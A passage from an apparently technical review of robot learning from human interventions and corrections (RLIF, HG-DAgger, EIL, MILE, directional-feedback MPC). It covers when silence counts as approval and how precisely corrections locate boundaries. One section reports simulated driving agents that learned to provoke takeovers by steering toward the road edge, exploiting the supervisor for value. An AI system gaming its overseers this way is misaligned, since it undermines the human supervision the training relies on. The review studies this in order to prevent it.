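| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

The most informative comparison is with random interventions. The random supervisor uses the same expert policy and the agent gets the same penalty of −1, but the timing of a takeover no longer depends on what the agent has just done. A good action is as likely as a bad one to come just before a takeover, so the agent cannot learn from the penalties which of its actions was better. With the weak walker expert, the score drops from 102.9 to 19.1. Since the expert's skill is the same in both cases, the difference must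 come from when the takeovers happen and which states they lead to.

With the strong walker expert, random interventions did nearly as well as ones timed by judgement, even though random timing doesn't indicate when the agent has made a mistake. This is probably because the penalty always falls on one of the agent's actions and never on the expert's. The expert's actions therefore look better on average, and the agent gradually learns to imitate them, which helps if the expert is good. The walker results fit this explanation closely, since random interventions from experts scoring about 110, 70 and 20 led to scores of 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1. The hopper results do not fit, since random interventions from an expert scoring about 15 still led to a score of 75.1. Scores with random interventions also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points in that hopper case.

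Copying remains competitive when the expert is good enough. When the strong walker expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7, slightly more than RLIF with judged interventions. RLIF's advantage is with weak experts, and there the starting data may also have helped. The demonstrations were sampled from expert-level recordings, and a policy cloned from them alone scored 65 on the hopper. Improving on that while a poor expert kept interrupting is still a considerable achievement, but RLIF did not have to learn to hop from interventions alone.

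Another experiment on the walker kept the expert the same but made the judgement worse by estimating value from lower-quality data. With an expert that scored about 20, the walker's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 with medium-quality data and to 33.6 with poor data. With an expert that scored about 110 and the poorest judgement, the walker averaged 78.9, with a standard deviation of 50, which was still below the 102.9 it reached with the weaker expert and good judgement.

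Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm and take over with a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. In the other task, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. One person's timing can therefore be good enough for short tasks, as each attempt lasted at most five seconds. The team compared judged and random interventions only in simulation.

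Later evidence is less favourable. Zhao and colleagues say that methods using only the intervention signal are limited to simulations and simple real tasks. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised simulated robot arms, and RLIF failed to learn either of two tasks within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps allowed. Those are small numbers of steps for reinforcement learning, but HG-DAgger made some progress in the same time. An agent that is only penalised for one course of action has to find a better one by trial, which tends to take longer than copying.

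### When an agent learns to provoke takeovers

In RLIF a takeover can only lower the agent's total reward, because no reward is above 0. When a method also gives credit for the person's actions, the agent can instead have an incentive to cause takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car without any reward from the environment. At each takeover, their method raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the agent had proposed. Training then passes these values back to earlier states, as in RLIF, so the states just before a takeover gain value from the person's highly valued actions. The agent can therefore learn to value driving towards the edge of the road, where the person is sure to take over, more than driving well.

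*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to reduce disturbance to the traffic behind the car, and also tested it without any penalty for takeovers. Without the penalty, the car learned to drive straight towards the road boundary. It reached its destination in 2% of unsupervised test runs, compared with 85% for the complete method. Li and colleagues had reported the same behaviour, with success rates of 0% and 83%. The later result adds only modest support to the earlier one, because both groups used the same simulator and nearly the same algorithm, and each ran this comparison once.

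The value estimates are enough to explain the behaviour that both papers describe as the agent abusing or tricking the person. The estimates measure how well the car does when the person can step in, but the car is tested alone.

The remedy is a cost on takeovers, with its own value estimate. Training adds up the expected future cost of each action, and the policy maximises the original value minus this sum. The cost spreads back to earlier actions just as the credit does, so driving towards the edge becomes less attractive. Only the first step of a takeover carries a cost:

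cost = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, each treated as an arrow whose components are steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

A flat penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but when both groups tried it, the car learned not to move. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because people took over late. By the time the person reacts, the agent may already be steering out of danger, and a flat penalty then punishes the correct action. The cosine penalty is almost zero when the agent's action agrees with the person's. However, it again requires the correcting action, or at least its direction, which a supervisor who only presses a stop button could not supply.

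RLIF also uses a flat penalty, yet its agents did not freeze. One reason may be that its simulated supervisor reacts immediately and compares each action with an expert's, so it also intervenes when a walker stands still.

*Q-OIL* prevents provocation in another way, with separate value estimates that keep its bonus for takeovers from reaching the actions that triggered them.

The size of the penalty for a takeover matters as well. Suppose a completed delivery is worth 1, whether the robot or a person finishes it. The robot completes 60% of its deliveries alone, and a person takes over and finishes the rest. If each takeover carries a penalty of c, attempting the delivery is worth 1 − 0.4c on average, and provoking a takeover every time is worth 1 − c. With no penalty the two are equal, and the robot gains nothing from learning to drive. With any positive penalty, attempting the delivery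 is worth more than provoking a takeover. But if c is greater than 2.5, the attempt is worth less than 0, and the robot does better to stay in the depot, provided that nobody intervenes to make it leave.

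## What does it tell an agent when the person does nothing?

When a supervisor could intervene but doesn't, some methods take that silence as approval, though HG-DAgger and RLIF do not. Silence suggests that nothing was wrong if the supervisor would have stepped in to correct a problem.

Jeon and colleagues' stop-button formula implies that doing nothing is informative, since it gives leaving the button alone a probability of 1 − P(stop). If a person is likely to press the button when the robot's plan is bad, then not pressing it makes it less likely that the plan is bad. The same reasoning applies when people can respond in several ways. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or tell it what to do, which suggests that switching it off suited the situation better.

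Silence counts as approval only if the person is watching, able to intervene in time, and willing to do so. Suppose the delivery robot passes 25 centimetres from the kerb and the supervisor doesn't intervene. The robot's log would look the same whether the supervisor was content with the distance, was reading a message, had lost the radio link, or thought the distance was too small but not worth a takeover.

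### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues built Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) on a strict version of these conditions. They assume that the expert considers some combinations of state and action "good enough" and doesn't interfere while the robot stays among them, even if the expert would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves them, the expert takes over and steers it back. The robot therefore only has to learn how to stay among these combinations, rather than the best action in every state.

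EIL gives every combination of state and action a score, Q(s, a), and the robot always chooses the action with the lowest score. A high score means a bad action. After each run, the computer sorts the recorded steps into three overlapping sets, and each set puts a constraint on Q:

| Set | Steps it contains | Constraint | Loss if Q violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The robot's steps until shortly before the takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
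| Bad | The robot's last steps before the takeover and, optionally, the person's first steps | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | All the person's steps | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | The sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all a′ |

The threshold B separates acceptable from unacceptable steps. Its value doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The experiments set it to 0. A step just after a takeover can belong to both the bad and the intervention sets. Its score should then be above B, because the robot is in a bad position, but below that of every alternative, because the person is choosing the best action available.

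The losses in the last column are hinge losses, which are zero while a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. With B = 0, a good-enough step that scores 0.3 has a loss of 0.3, and one that scores −0.2 has a loss of zero. Hinge losses provide a gradient for training, whereas a count of violations would express the goal more directly but changes only in whole-number jumps. When the score is a weighted sum of features, as it was in the car experiments, every local minimum of a hinge loss is also a global one. The total loss adds the first two kinds to λ times the third, with λ = 1 in the experiments.

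As written, all three losses are zero if everything scores exactly B, even though such scores don't separate good steps from bad ones. An implementation therefore has to keep the scores of bad steps some distance above B, or exclude this solution in another way.

Someone must also decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, which was about three metres for their small car. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually settled on the path into trouble about 15 steps before it got there. The expert's reaction time was much shorter than that, so it mattered less to the choice. They expected a poor choice to gradually reduce EIL's performance to that of HG-DAgger, but no lower.

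### The guarantee

EIL works in rounds, like DAgger, and refits Q to all the data after each one. Let θᵢ be the parameters of Q in round i, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the average loss that parameters θ would have on the steps collected in that round. After N rounds, the best single set of parameters in hindsight has an average loss of

ε = min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ).

The regret is the extra loss of the policies that the robot really used:

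γ = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − ε.

Regret here compares the learner with the best fixed parameters, whereas the comparison for behavioural cloning was with the person. The average loss of the N policies is ε + γ by definition, and the best of them can't be worse than the average. So at least one policy satisfies

loss on the states it reaches itself ≤ ε + γ.

If the losses are strongly convex, fitting Q to all the data in every round makes γ shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. As with DAgger, this gives a guarantee about the states the robot's own policy leads to, but the expert doesn't have to label all of them.

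The proof also works with the good-enough and bad labels alone, so a robot can learn this way even if its supervisor has only an emergency stop. But the bound only concerns how well the policy agrees with the labels. If the supervisor slept through the run, a policy that drives along the road can have a loss of zero.

### What copying recoveries leaves out

HG-DAgger corresponds to using only the third loss. The theorem still holds, but it then promises only that the policy will imitate recoveries well. Spencer and colleagues give an example with two choices in a row. Turning left at the first junction leads to a place the expert doesn't accept, and turning right avoids it. Whenever the learner goes left, the expert takes over and turns left at the second junction. Counting one for each bad step or wrongly copied action, the four possible policies compare as follows:

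| First junction | Second junction | Copying loss | Loss from good-enough and bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 | 2 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the top row gets into trouble on every run and recovers perfectly, so the expert has to keep taking over. Its copying loss is zero, as it is for a policy that never gets into trouble, so a learner that only copies recoveries has no basis for choosing between them. In practice, HG-DAgger starts with ordinary demonstrations, which would probably show a right turn at the first junction. The example therefore covers what an agent can learn from takeovers alone.

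### The small-car experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a car one tenth of full size. At each step the car chose among 64 short paths, scoring each by whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how near it came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from a rough reference route. All methods began with deliberately bad parameters and one example drive. On the real car, the researchers ran up to 24 rounds of 70 steps at a sharp right turn:

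| | Expert's steps until the car stopped colliding | All steps until then | Jerkiness of final policy | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions before EIL did, with 28% fewer expert steps and half as much driving. But EIL's final policy drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger's weaved, and its jerkiness, a measure of how much the steering angle keeps changing, was about 60% higher. This is plausible, since most of HG-DAgger's data were abrupt recoveries, while EIL also used the smooth stretches that the expert had let pass and marked the swerves before each takeover as bad. Smoothness alone doesn't make a policy good, however, since the cloned policy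 was the smoothest of all and never stopped hitting things.

On the real car, learning from silence improved the style of driving but did not make the car safe any sooner. This evidence is limited to one corner and one expert, who had practised intervening consistently. In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert steps and fewer total steps than any other method. But the simulated expert scored actions by the same features as the learner and intervened exactly when a score crossed a threshold, which is how EIL assumes an expert behaves.

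An intermediate value of that threshold gave the best results. After 200 steps, an eager expert had used more effort and had kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from. A very passive expert almost never intervened, and the car failed to learn. Silence alone teaches little, because a supervisor who lets everything pass gives the learner no rejected steps to compare with the approved ones.

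In a further experiment, using a simulated racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it mistook bad steps for good ones and vice versa. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then levelled off. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice supervisor might affect learning in a similar way. Wrongly approved steps can't fully explain the levelling off, though, because it also happened with HG-DAgger, which doesn't learn from silence.

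### Modelling the decision to step in

EIL treats all silent steps alike. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model how a person decides whether to intervene. They give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The person steps in if they expect the robot to knock the jar off, and is more likely to do so if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. They have to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on their expectation and on what is at stake:

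P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. Statisticians call this a probit model. If c = 2 and the person's action would be better than the robot's by 3, the person intervenes with a probability of 84%. The probability falls to 16% if the action would be better by 1, and to 2% if there is no difference. Silence is therefore good evidence against a large error but weak evidence against a small one. The effort term also corrects the stop-button formula's prediction for a person who sees no difference.

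The method learns without being told these values. It assumes that the probability of the person choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. One network learns the person's policy, which the robot will use, and another learns what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks so that the formula predicts when the person intervened and when they didn't. It also teaches the policy to copy the person's actions during takeovers. When the person doesn't intervene, training pulls the policy towards what they expected the robot to do, because the formula would have predicted a takeover if they had strongly preferred something else.

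In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. The three robot-arm tasks used only 15 supervised runs each. However, the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so MILE had a correct model of its supervisor from the start. The test on a real arm is more convincing because a person supervised it. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, which its initial policy could not do even after training on 120 demonstrations. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

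Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the same task. Their model was better at predicting when these people would intervene than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and a network trained on earlier rounds to classify steps directly. But the participants intervened about 30–40% of the time, so the study doesn't show how well the model would predict rare interventions.

The formula uses only the present state, but people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. In data from eight other supervisors, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the momentary value of the robot's actions was almost the same whether or not people intervened, which is hard to reconcile with this kind of model.

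### When silence means disapproval

Some people do nothing when they disapprove. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual dog to run to the side of the screen that a rat was coming from. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so silence meant that the dog had made a mistake. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Only 6 followed the pattern that EIL assumes, in which the trainer punishes wrong moves and ignores correct ones. In the other 3, the trainer seldom responded.

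The researchers had recruited some participants from dog-training groups, where training by reward is common. Among online workers, most trainers responded to both kinds of move, but even there, only 4 of 519 sessions included punishment and no reward.

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by three numbers. The trainer does nothing with probability μ₊ after a move they think correct and μ₋ after one they think wrong, and they misjudge a move with probability ε. Then

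P(nothing | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(nothing | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose a trainer who mostly rewards stays silent after 10% of the moves they judge correct (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of those they judge wrong (μ₋ = 0.9), and misjudges 5% of moves (ε = 0.05). Silence then follows 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones, so it is about six times as likely after a wrong move. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped, and silence is equally strong evidence that the move was correct.

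A simulated trainer of the punishing kind shows how much is at stake. The learner had to work out which destination the trainer had in mind on a grid, and which obstacles to avoid:

| How the learner treated silence | Steps needed | Rewards and punishments needed |
|---|---|---|
| As approval, which was right | 51 | 11 |
| By inferring the trainer's habits | 76 | 15 |
| As uninformative | 191 | 37 |
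| As disapproval | Failed in most runs | – |

In a study with real trainers, the version of the agent that inferred their habits learned the task completely in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. The inference isn't always stable, because some trainers change their habits. One participant rewarded successes at first and started punishing mistakes once the dog they were training had "learned" the task, so silence after a mistake became less likely as training went on.

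If a supervisor can only take over, their inaction can't be mistaken for a withheld reward, because they have no reward to give. That confusion becomes possible when the interface lets them approve as well as object.

### Ordinary drivers

EIL's experts practised being consistent. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* applied EIL's distinction between good and bad states in a moving simulator, with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The system controlled only the car's speed. Wherever the driver did nothing, it kept its planned speed for the next drive. Where the driver pressed a pedal, it started the change earlier than the driver had, because the driver had probably reacted late. It moved the start back by half the length of the intervention, up to the distance covered in three seconds. It then averaged the driver's speed with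 its own, because people tend to overcorrect machines.

Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 out of 5 with the ordinary system to 4.27 with the learning one. Satisfaction with the speeds rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. Every participant drove the ordinary system first, so some of the change may come from getting used to the road and the simulator. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the change came from treating silence as acceptance, because every version of the learning system did so.

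The system also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found the results irritating to undo. Earlier research by the same group had found that drivers can be inconsistent, regularly intervening in one curve but not in a similar one. The lack of intervention in the second curve is therefore poor evidence about the first, so the system adjusted its speed separately for each place.

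The study also contains a clear case in which silence did not mean approval. At the end of each set of drives, participants had to complete one drive without intervening so they could judge the system as a whole. When they did this with the ordinary system, a learner recording the drive would have found no objections, although the same people then gave the system's speeds a mediocre rating.

### How inattention weakens approval

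A short calculation shows how quickly approval loses force. Suppose the delivery robot passes the kerb at a new distance, and acceptable and unacceptable are equally likely beforehand. An attentive supervisor always takes over if the distance is unacceptable and never does if it is acceptable. With probability u the supervisor is not attentive and does nothing in either case. Silence then has a probability of 1 if the distance is acceptable and u if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule

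P(acceptable | silence) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5u) = 1 / (1 + u).

| Chance of inattention, u | 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the distance is acceptable | 100% | 91% | 77% | 67% | 50% |

If the supervisor is certain to be inattentive (u = 100%), the robot learns nothing from silence. The same formula applies if u is the chance that the supervisor trusts the robot too much to object, or finds a takeover too much effort. Inattention makes takeovers rarer and the silence between them less informative. A takeover is still conclusive in this model, whatever the value of u, because an inattentive supervisor never takes over.

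Repeated silence is stronger evidence than a single silence only if the supervisor's lapses in attention are independent. If the supervisor has a fresh 50% chance of looking away on each pass, five silent passes raise the probability that the driving is acceptable to the supervisor to 97%. But if there is a 50% chance that the supervisor never watches this part of the route, five silent passes leave it at 67%, the same as after one. EIL adds a separate loss for every silent step, so a long stretch of unwatched driving would count as a great deal of approval.

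*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* lists several reasons people stay silent too long. They get distracted, some errors become visible only after they have built up, and supervisors come to trust a policy that has recovered from small mistakes before. During that paper's data collection, the expert sometimes saw the car going wrong and waited to see if it would correct itself. Participants in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* also described giving the robot time to sort out a problem before they stepped in. Trust is a particular problem for a learner because it grows as the policy improves, so silence becomes less informative just as interventions become rare.

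The study of delayed interventions tested EIL under these conditions, on a simulated highway with human supervisors. All of EIL's test drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 34% for the study's own method, which accounts for how late each intervention was. EIL also drove fastest and covered only a quarter of HG-DAgger's distance. The researchers explain that late takeovers left bad driving among the steps EIL counted as good, which made its scores too optimistic. This happened even though they labelled none of the 30 steps before a takeover as good. EIL can therefore do much worse than HG-DAgger, contrary to what Spencer and colleagues expected. In other tests, however, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger at a roundabout (30% against 36%) and about equally often at a left turn across traffic (44% against 45%).

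With robot gating, silence is little evidence of approval. The volunteers who supervised robots with ThriftyDAgger played a memory game until the software called them, so u in the calculation above was close to 100% between calls. Their silence showed only that the software's estimates of novelty and risk had stayed below the thresholds. A learner that marked those steps as good enough would be training on its own estimates as if they were human approval.

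## How precisely does one correction locate the start of a forbidden region?

The boundary lies somewhere between the last behaviour the person accepted and the point where they took over. The correction locates it more precisely when that gap is small and when there are few things the person might have objected to.

### One takeover on a ten-metre line

In the simplest example, the delivery robot drives along a straight path 10 metres long, and the supervisor objects only if it goes past a certain point. That point is initially equally likely to be anywhere on the path. The supervisor checks the robot after each metre and takes over immediately if it has passed the point.

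Information theory measures what the robot learns in bits. An observation that halves the range of possible positions provides one bit, and one that reduces it to a quarter provides two. In general,

information = log₂(range before / range after).

Suppose the supervisor lets the robot pass at 6 metres and takes over at 7:

| What the robot knows | Where the boundary can lie | Information |
|---|---|---|
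| Silence up to 6 m | Between 6 and 10 m | log₂(10/4) = 1.32 bits |
| Takeover at 7 m | Between 0 and 7 m | log₂(10/7) = 0.51 bits |
| Both | Between 6 and 7 m | log₂(10/1) = 3.32 bits |

The takeover by itself provides the least information, 0.51 bits. A robot would have only the takeover to learn from if its software discarded the drive leading up to it, as HG-DAgger does. The takeover and the earlier observation that 6 metres was acceptable provide 1.83 bits if their separate values are added, but more when they are used together. Once the robot knows that 6 metres was acceptable, the takeover cuts the remaining range from 4 metres to 1, which provides 2 bits instead of 0.51. A correction is therefore most informative when the learner can pair it with accepted behaviour nearby. If the supervisor checked every 10 centimetres, the pair would locate the boundary to within 10 centimetres and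 provide 6.64 bits.

The supervisor's silence before the takeover is evidence only if they were watching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the supervisor looked up only when the robot reached 7 metres. A boundary anywhere in the first 6 metres could then also have led to a takeover at 7. Because those 6 metres make up so much of the line, the probability that the boundary lies between 6 and 7 metres falls from 100% to 45%, and the information falls from 3.32 bits to 0.92. Reaction delay and the caution margin, which the example leaves out, would also shift the bracket.

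### Random labels, chosen labels and labels along a path

Learning theorists have studied the same problem on a line of length 1, where each labelled point shows which side of the threshold it is on. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of obtaining the labels. If n points fall at random, they are about 1/n apart, and the learner knows only that the threshold lies between two neighbouring points with different labels. Its error is therefore of order 1/n. If the learner can choose each point, it can ask about the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves the range and the error is of order 2⁻ⁿ. To reach an error of 0.001, it needs about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just on each side. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the contrast between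 random and chosen labels as the standard example of the benefit of letting a learner ask questions.

A takeover and the last silent check before it have the same form as the teacher's pair, but the robot's path determines the two points, and the gap between them is the distance the robot moved between checks. This puts interventions between random and chosen labels. In a single drive with n evenly spaced checks, the error is of order 1/n, no better than with random labels, although the person has to act only once. If the robot then went back to 6 metres and advanced in steps of 10 centimetres, a second takeover would shrink the range tenfold, whereas an answer in a binary search only halves it. Delivering parcels doesn't require this repeated approach. The robot passes near the boundary when a delivery takes it there, and after a takeover it tends to keep away.

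Recognising which situations would be informative helps little if the agent can't choose when to meet them. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) describes an algorithm that receives points in random order and asks for a label only when it can't work one out from earlier answers. It still needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while a learner that chooses its points needs on the order of log(1/ε).

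Choosing freely is expensive for anything that has to travel. Lipor, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Distance-Penalized Active Learning Using Quantile Search*, wanted a boat to find the edge of a low-oxygen zone in Lake Erie, whose central basin is about 80 kilometres wide. A binary search would send the boat back and forth across it. In their method, the boat moves only a fraction 1/m of the remaining range before each measurement, forwards if it hasn't yet crossed the edge and backwards if it has. When m = 2 this is a binary search, and as m grows it approaches a continuous sweep. For a line of length 1 and noiseless measurements, they prove that

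average error after n measurements = ¼ [((m − 1)/m)² + (1/m)²]ⁿ

average distance travelled = m / (2m − 2).

On the 10-metre line, these formulas give the following costs for an average error of at most 1 centimetre:

| Share of the remaining range covered per move | Measurements | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 10 m |
| 1/5 | 15 | 6.25 m |
| 1/20 | 56 | 5.26 m |

A boat can cross the edge of a low-oxygen zone without doing harm. But a robot that searched for the kerb boundary by repeatedly halving the search range would enter the forbidden region on about half of its attempts, which supervision is meant to prevent.

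### From a line to many dimensions

A single number describes the boundary on a line, but on a real pavement the acceptable distance from the kerb may depend on the robot's speed, its angle to the road and its distance from the nearest pedestrian. If an engineer divides each of these three quantities into ten levels, and the acceptable distance can differ for every combination, there are 1,000 thresholds to find, each like the one on the 10-metre line. A takeover brackets only one of them, so it provides little information about the boundary's shape.

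Assuming a flat boundary makes the problem much smaller. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) reviews results showing that labeling random points still takes on the order of d/ε labels, where d is the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that choosing which points to label can reduce this number exponentially when the points follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

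Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples are enough to teach a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, if the learner draws it halfway between them and at right angles to the line that joins them. For this to work, the teacher has to place the examples directly opposite each other across the boundary, but a drifting robot usually crosses at a slant. If the robot's path is at 30 degrees to the kerb, and the learner uses the last accepted position and the first rejected one as its two examples, it would draw a boundary 60 degrees off the kerb's true direction.

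The space of possible standards offers another way to picture what a correction achieves. Suppose the value of a course of events is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ, and the learner has to find the weights w. The inequality that Jeon and colleagues draw from a press of the stop button then becomes a constraint on the weights:

w · (φ(halt now) − φ(carry on)) ≥ 0.

Choosing one course over another rules out the feature weights on one side of a flat surface. A feature that has the same value in both courses drops out of the difference, so the choice provides no information about its weight. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a person prefers a path around a rug to one across it, and since both paths end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much the goal matters. A stop near the kerb has the opposite problem, because halting and carrying on differ in speed, progress and distance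 from the road, and one inequality can't separate their effects.

### Cutting the possibilities with the direction of a correction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, turn each correction into a cut of this kind and prove a limit on how many corrections the robot can need. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. A plan ξ is acceptable if

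g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

Engineers choose the features φ, and the robot has to learn the r weights θ. It plans by minimising

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ)),

where J is the ordinary cost of the task and γ is a small positive number. The logarithm makes B grow without limit as g approaches zero, which keeps the plan inside the boundary.

The person corrects the robot with a command such as "left" or "up", and the method uses only the command's direction. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, moving in this direction would reduce B if θ were the person's own weights. The method therefore rules out any weights for which the correction would increase B. Since g is a weighted sum, this condition is a linear inequality, which cuts the space of possible weights along a flat surface.

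The cut always passes through the robot's current weights, because the robot's plan already minimises B for those weights and no small change to the plan would improve it under them. If the current weights are near the edge of the remaining set, a cut may remove only a sliver. The robot therefore uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. With r weights, each correction then leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, which is half for two weights and 95% for 20.

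The limit on the number of corrections follows from this shrinkage. Suppose the weights that would satisfy the person include a ball of radius ρ. No valid cut removes any of that ball, so the remaining volume can never fall below the ball's. If V₀ is the initial volume and τᵣ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions, the robot must find satisfactory weights within

K = ln(τᵣρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

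corrections, rounded up. The table compares this limit with the number of corrections in three of the experiments. Simulated supervisors corrected the pendulum and the two-link arm, and people corrected the drone. For the drone, the limit assumes a ball of radius 10, while each weight can lie anywhere between −80 and 100.

| Task | Weights | Limit K | Corrections used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | 11.8 on average |
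| Two-link arm | 5 | 69 | 25 to 30 |
| Drone | 20 | about 1,200 | 15.7 on average when successful |

Xie and colleagues give 17.28 for the pendulum, but that figure omits the factor π for the area of a circle. With π included, the formula gives 15.6. On the same task, a method that also used the size of each correction needed 240 corrections on average. Weights drawn at random from the remaining set needed 11.9, though with more variation between runs, so placing the weights at the centre mattered less than the proof might suggest.

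The limit grows quickly with the number of weights, but the people correcting the drone stayed far below it. They stopped correcting it once it did its task, which required only part of the boundary to be right.

#### The user studies

Fifteen people took part in two simulated games and an experiment with a real robot arm. In the drone game, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a narrow gate whose position it hadn't been given. A trial succeeded if the drone reached its targets six times in a row without a collision, and failed if the participant gave up or made more than 25 corrections. Participants succeeded in 89.3% of trials. The success rate was the same in the other game, where an arm had to reach through a slot, and successful trials took 16.5 corrections. The real arm had to pour water into a sink while moving past it, and participants corrected the arm by pushing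 it. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections.

These averages leave out the failed trials, most of which Xie and colleagues attribute to corrections in the wrong direction. One participant sent the drone up at the start and could not fix the mistake afterwards. The method rules out weights permanently, so a single wrong correction can eliminate the correct ones. In Jeon and colleagues' probabilistic formula, a mistaken choice only makes the true weights less likely, without eliminating them.

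#### When no weights fit

The robot's initial range of weights may also exclude the right ones. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining set of weights then shrinks towards the edge of that range. If the robot's weights are very close to the edge after the permitted number of corrections, the program reports that the range was probably wrong. In a pendulum test with too small a range, the weights moved steadily towards the edge and the program stopped after seven corrections.

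This is a useful check, because most methods would return their best guess even though it was wrong. But the proof assumes that correct weights exist somewhere outside the range. If the supervisor is reacting to a pushchair and none of the features measure pushchairs, no weights are correct, and the theorem doesn't apply. Engineers who see the warning can widen the range, but they may need to add a feature instead.

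#### Corrections that come while the robot is safe

The method also assumes that the robot's plan is still acceptable when the person corrects it, that is, g(ξ) < 0 for the person's own weights. Xie and colleagues argue that correcting a vehicle after a crash is useless, so people act beforehand. This assumption gives a further cut, ruling out all weights under which the current plan would be forbidden.

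On the 10-metre line, the takeover at 7 metres meant that the robot had already passed the boundary. Under Xie and colleagues' assumption, a correction at 7 metres means that the robot has not yet reached it. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people act before or after the boundary. If a person corrects the drone because its plan leads into the gate, the assumption may already be false, and the extra cut can remove the correct weights.

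The assumption also means that a correction marks a plan the person would improve, rather than one they would forbid. Participants were supposed to press an emergency-stop key when the robot did violate their standard, but the program only reset the robot. It didn't update the weights, so it learned nothing from the clearest negative evidence it had.

### When a label covers a whole segment

A takeover at least happens at a known time. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies less precise feedback, in which an evaluator reviews recordings between rounds of training and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A ten-step segment has 1,024 possible patterns of safe and unsafe steps. A "safe" label means that every step was safe, but an "unsafe" label rules out only that one pattern and leaves the other 1,023.

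In principle, the learner can use the fact that a segment is safe only if all its steps are, and multiply their probabilities. With long segments the product is close to zero and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the separate steps. If a step occurs g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best classifier estimates

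P(step is safe) = g / (g + b),

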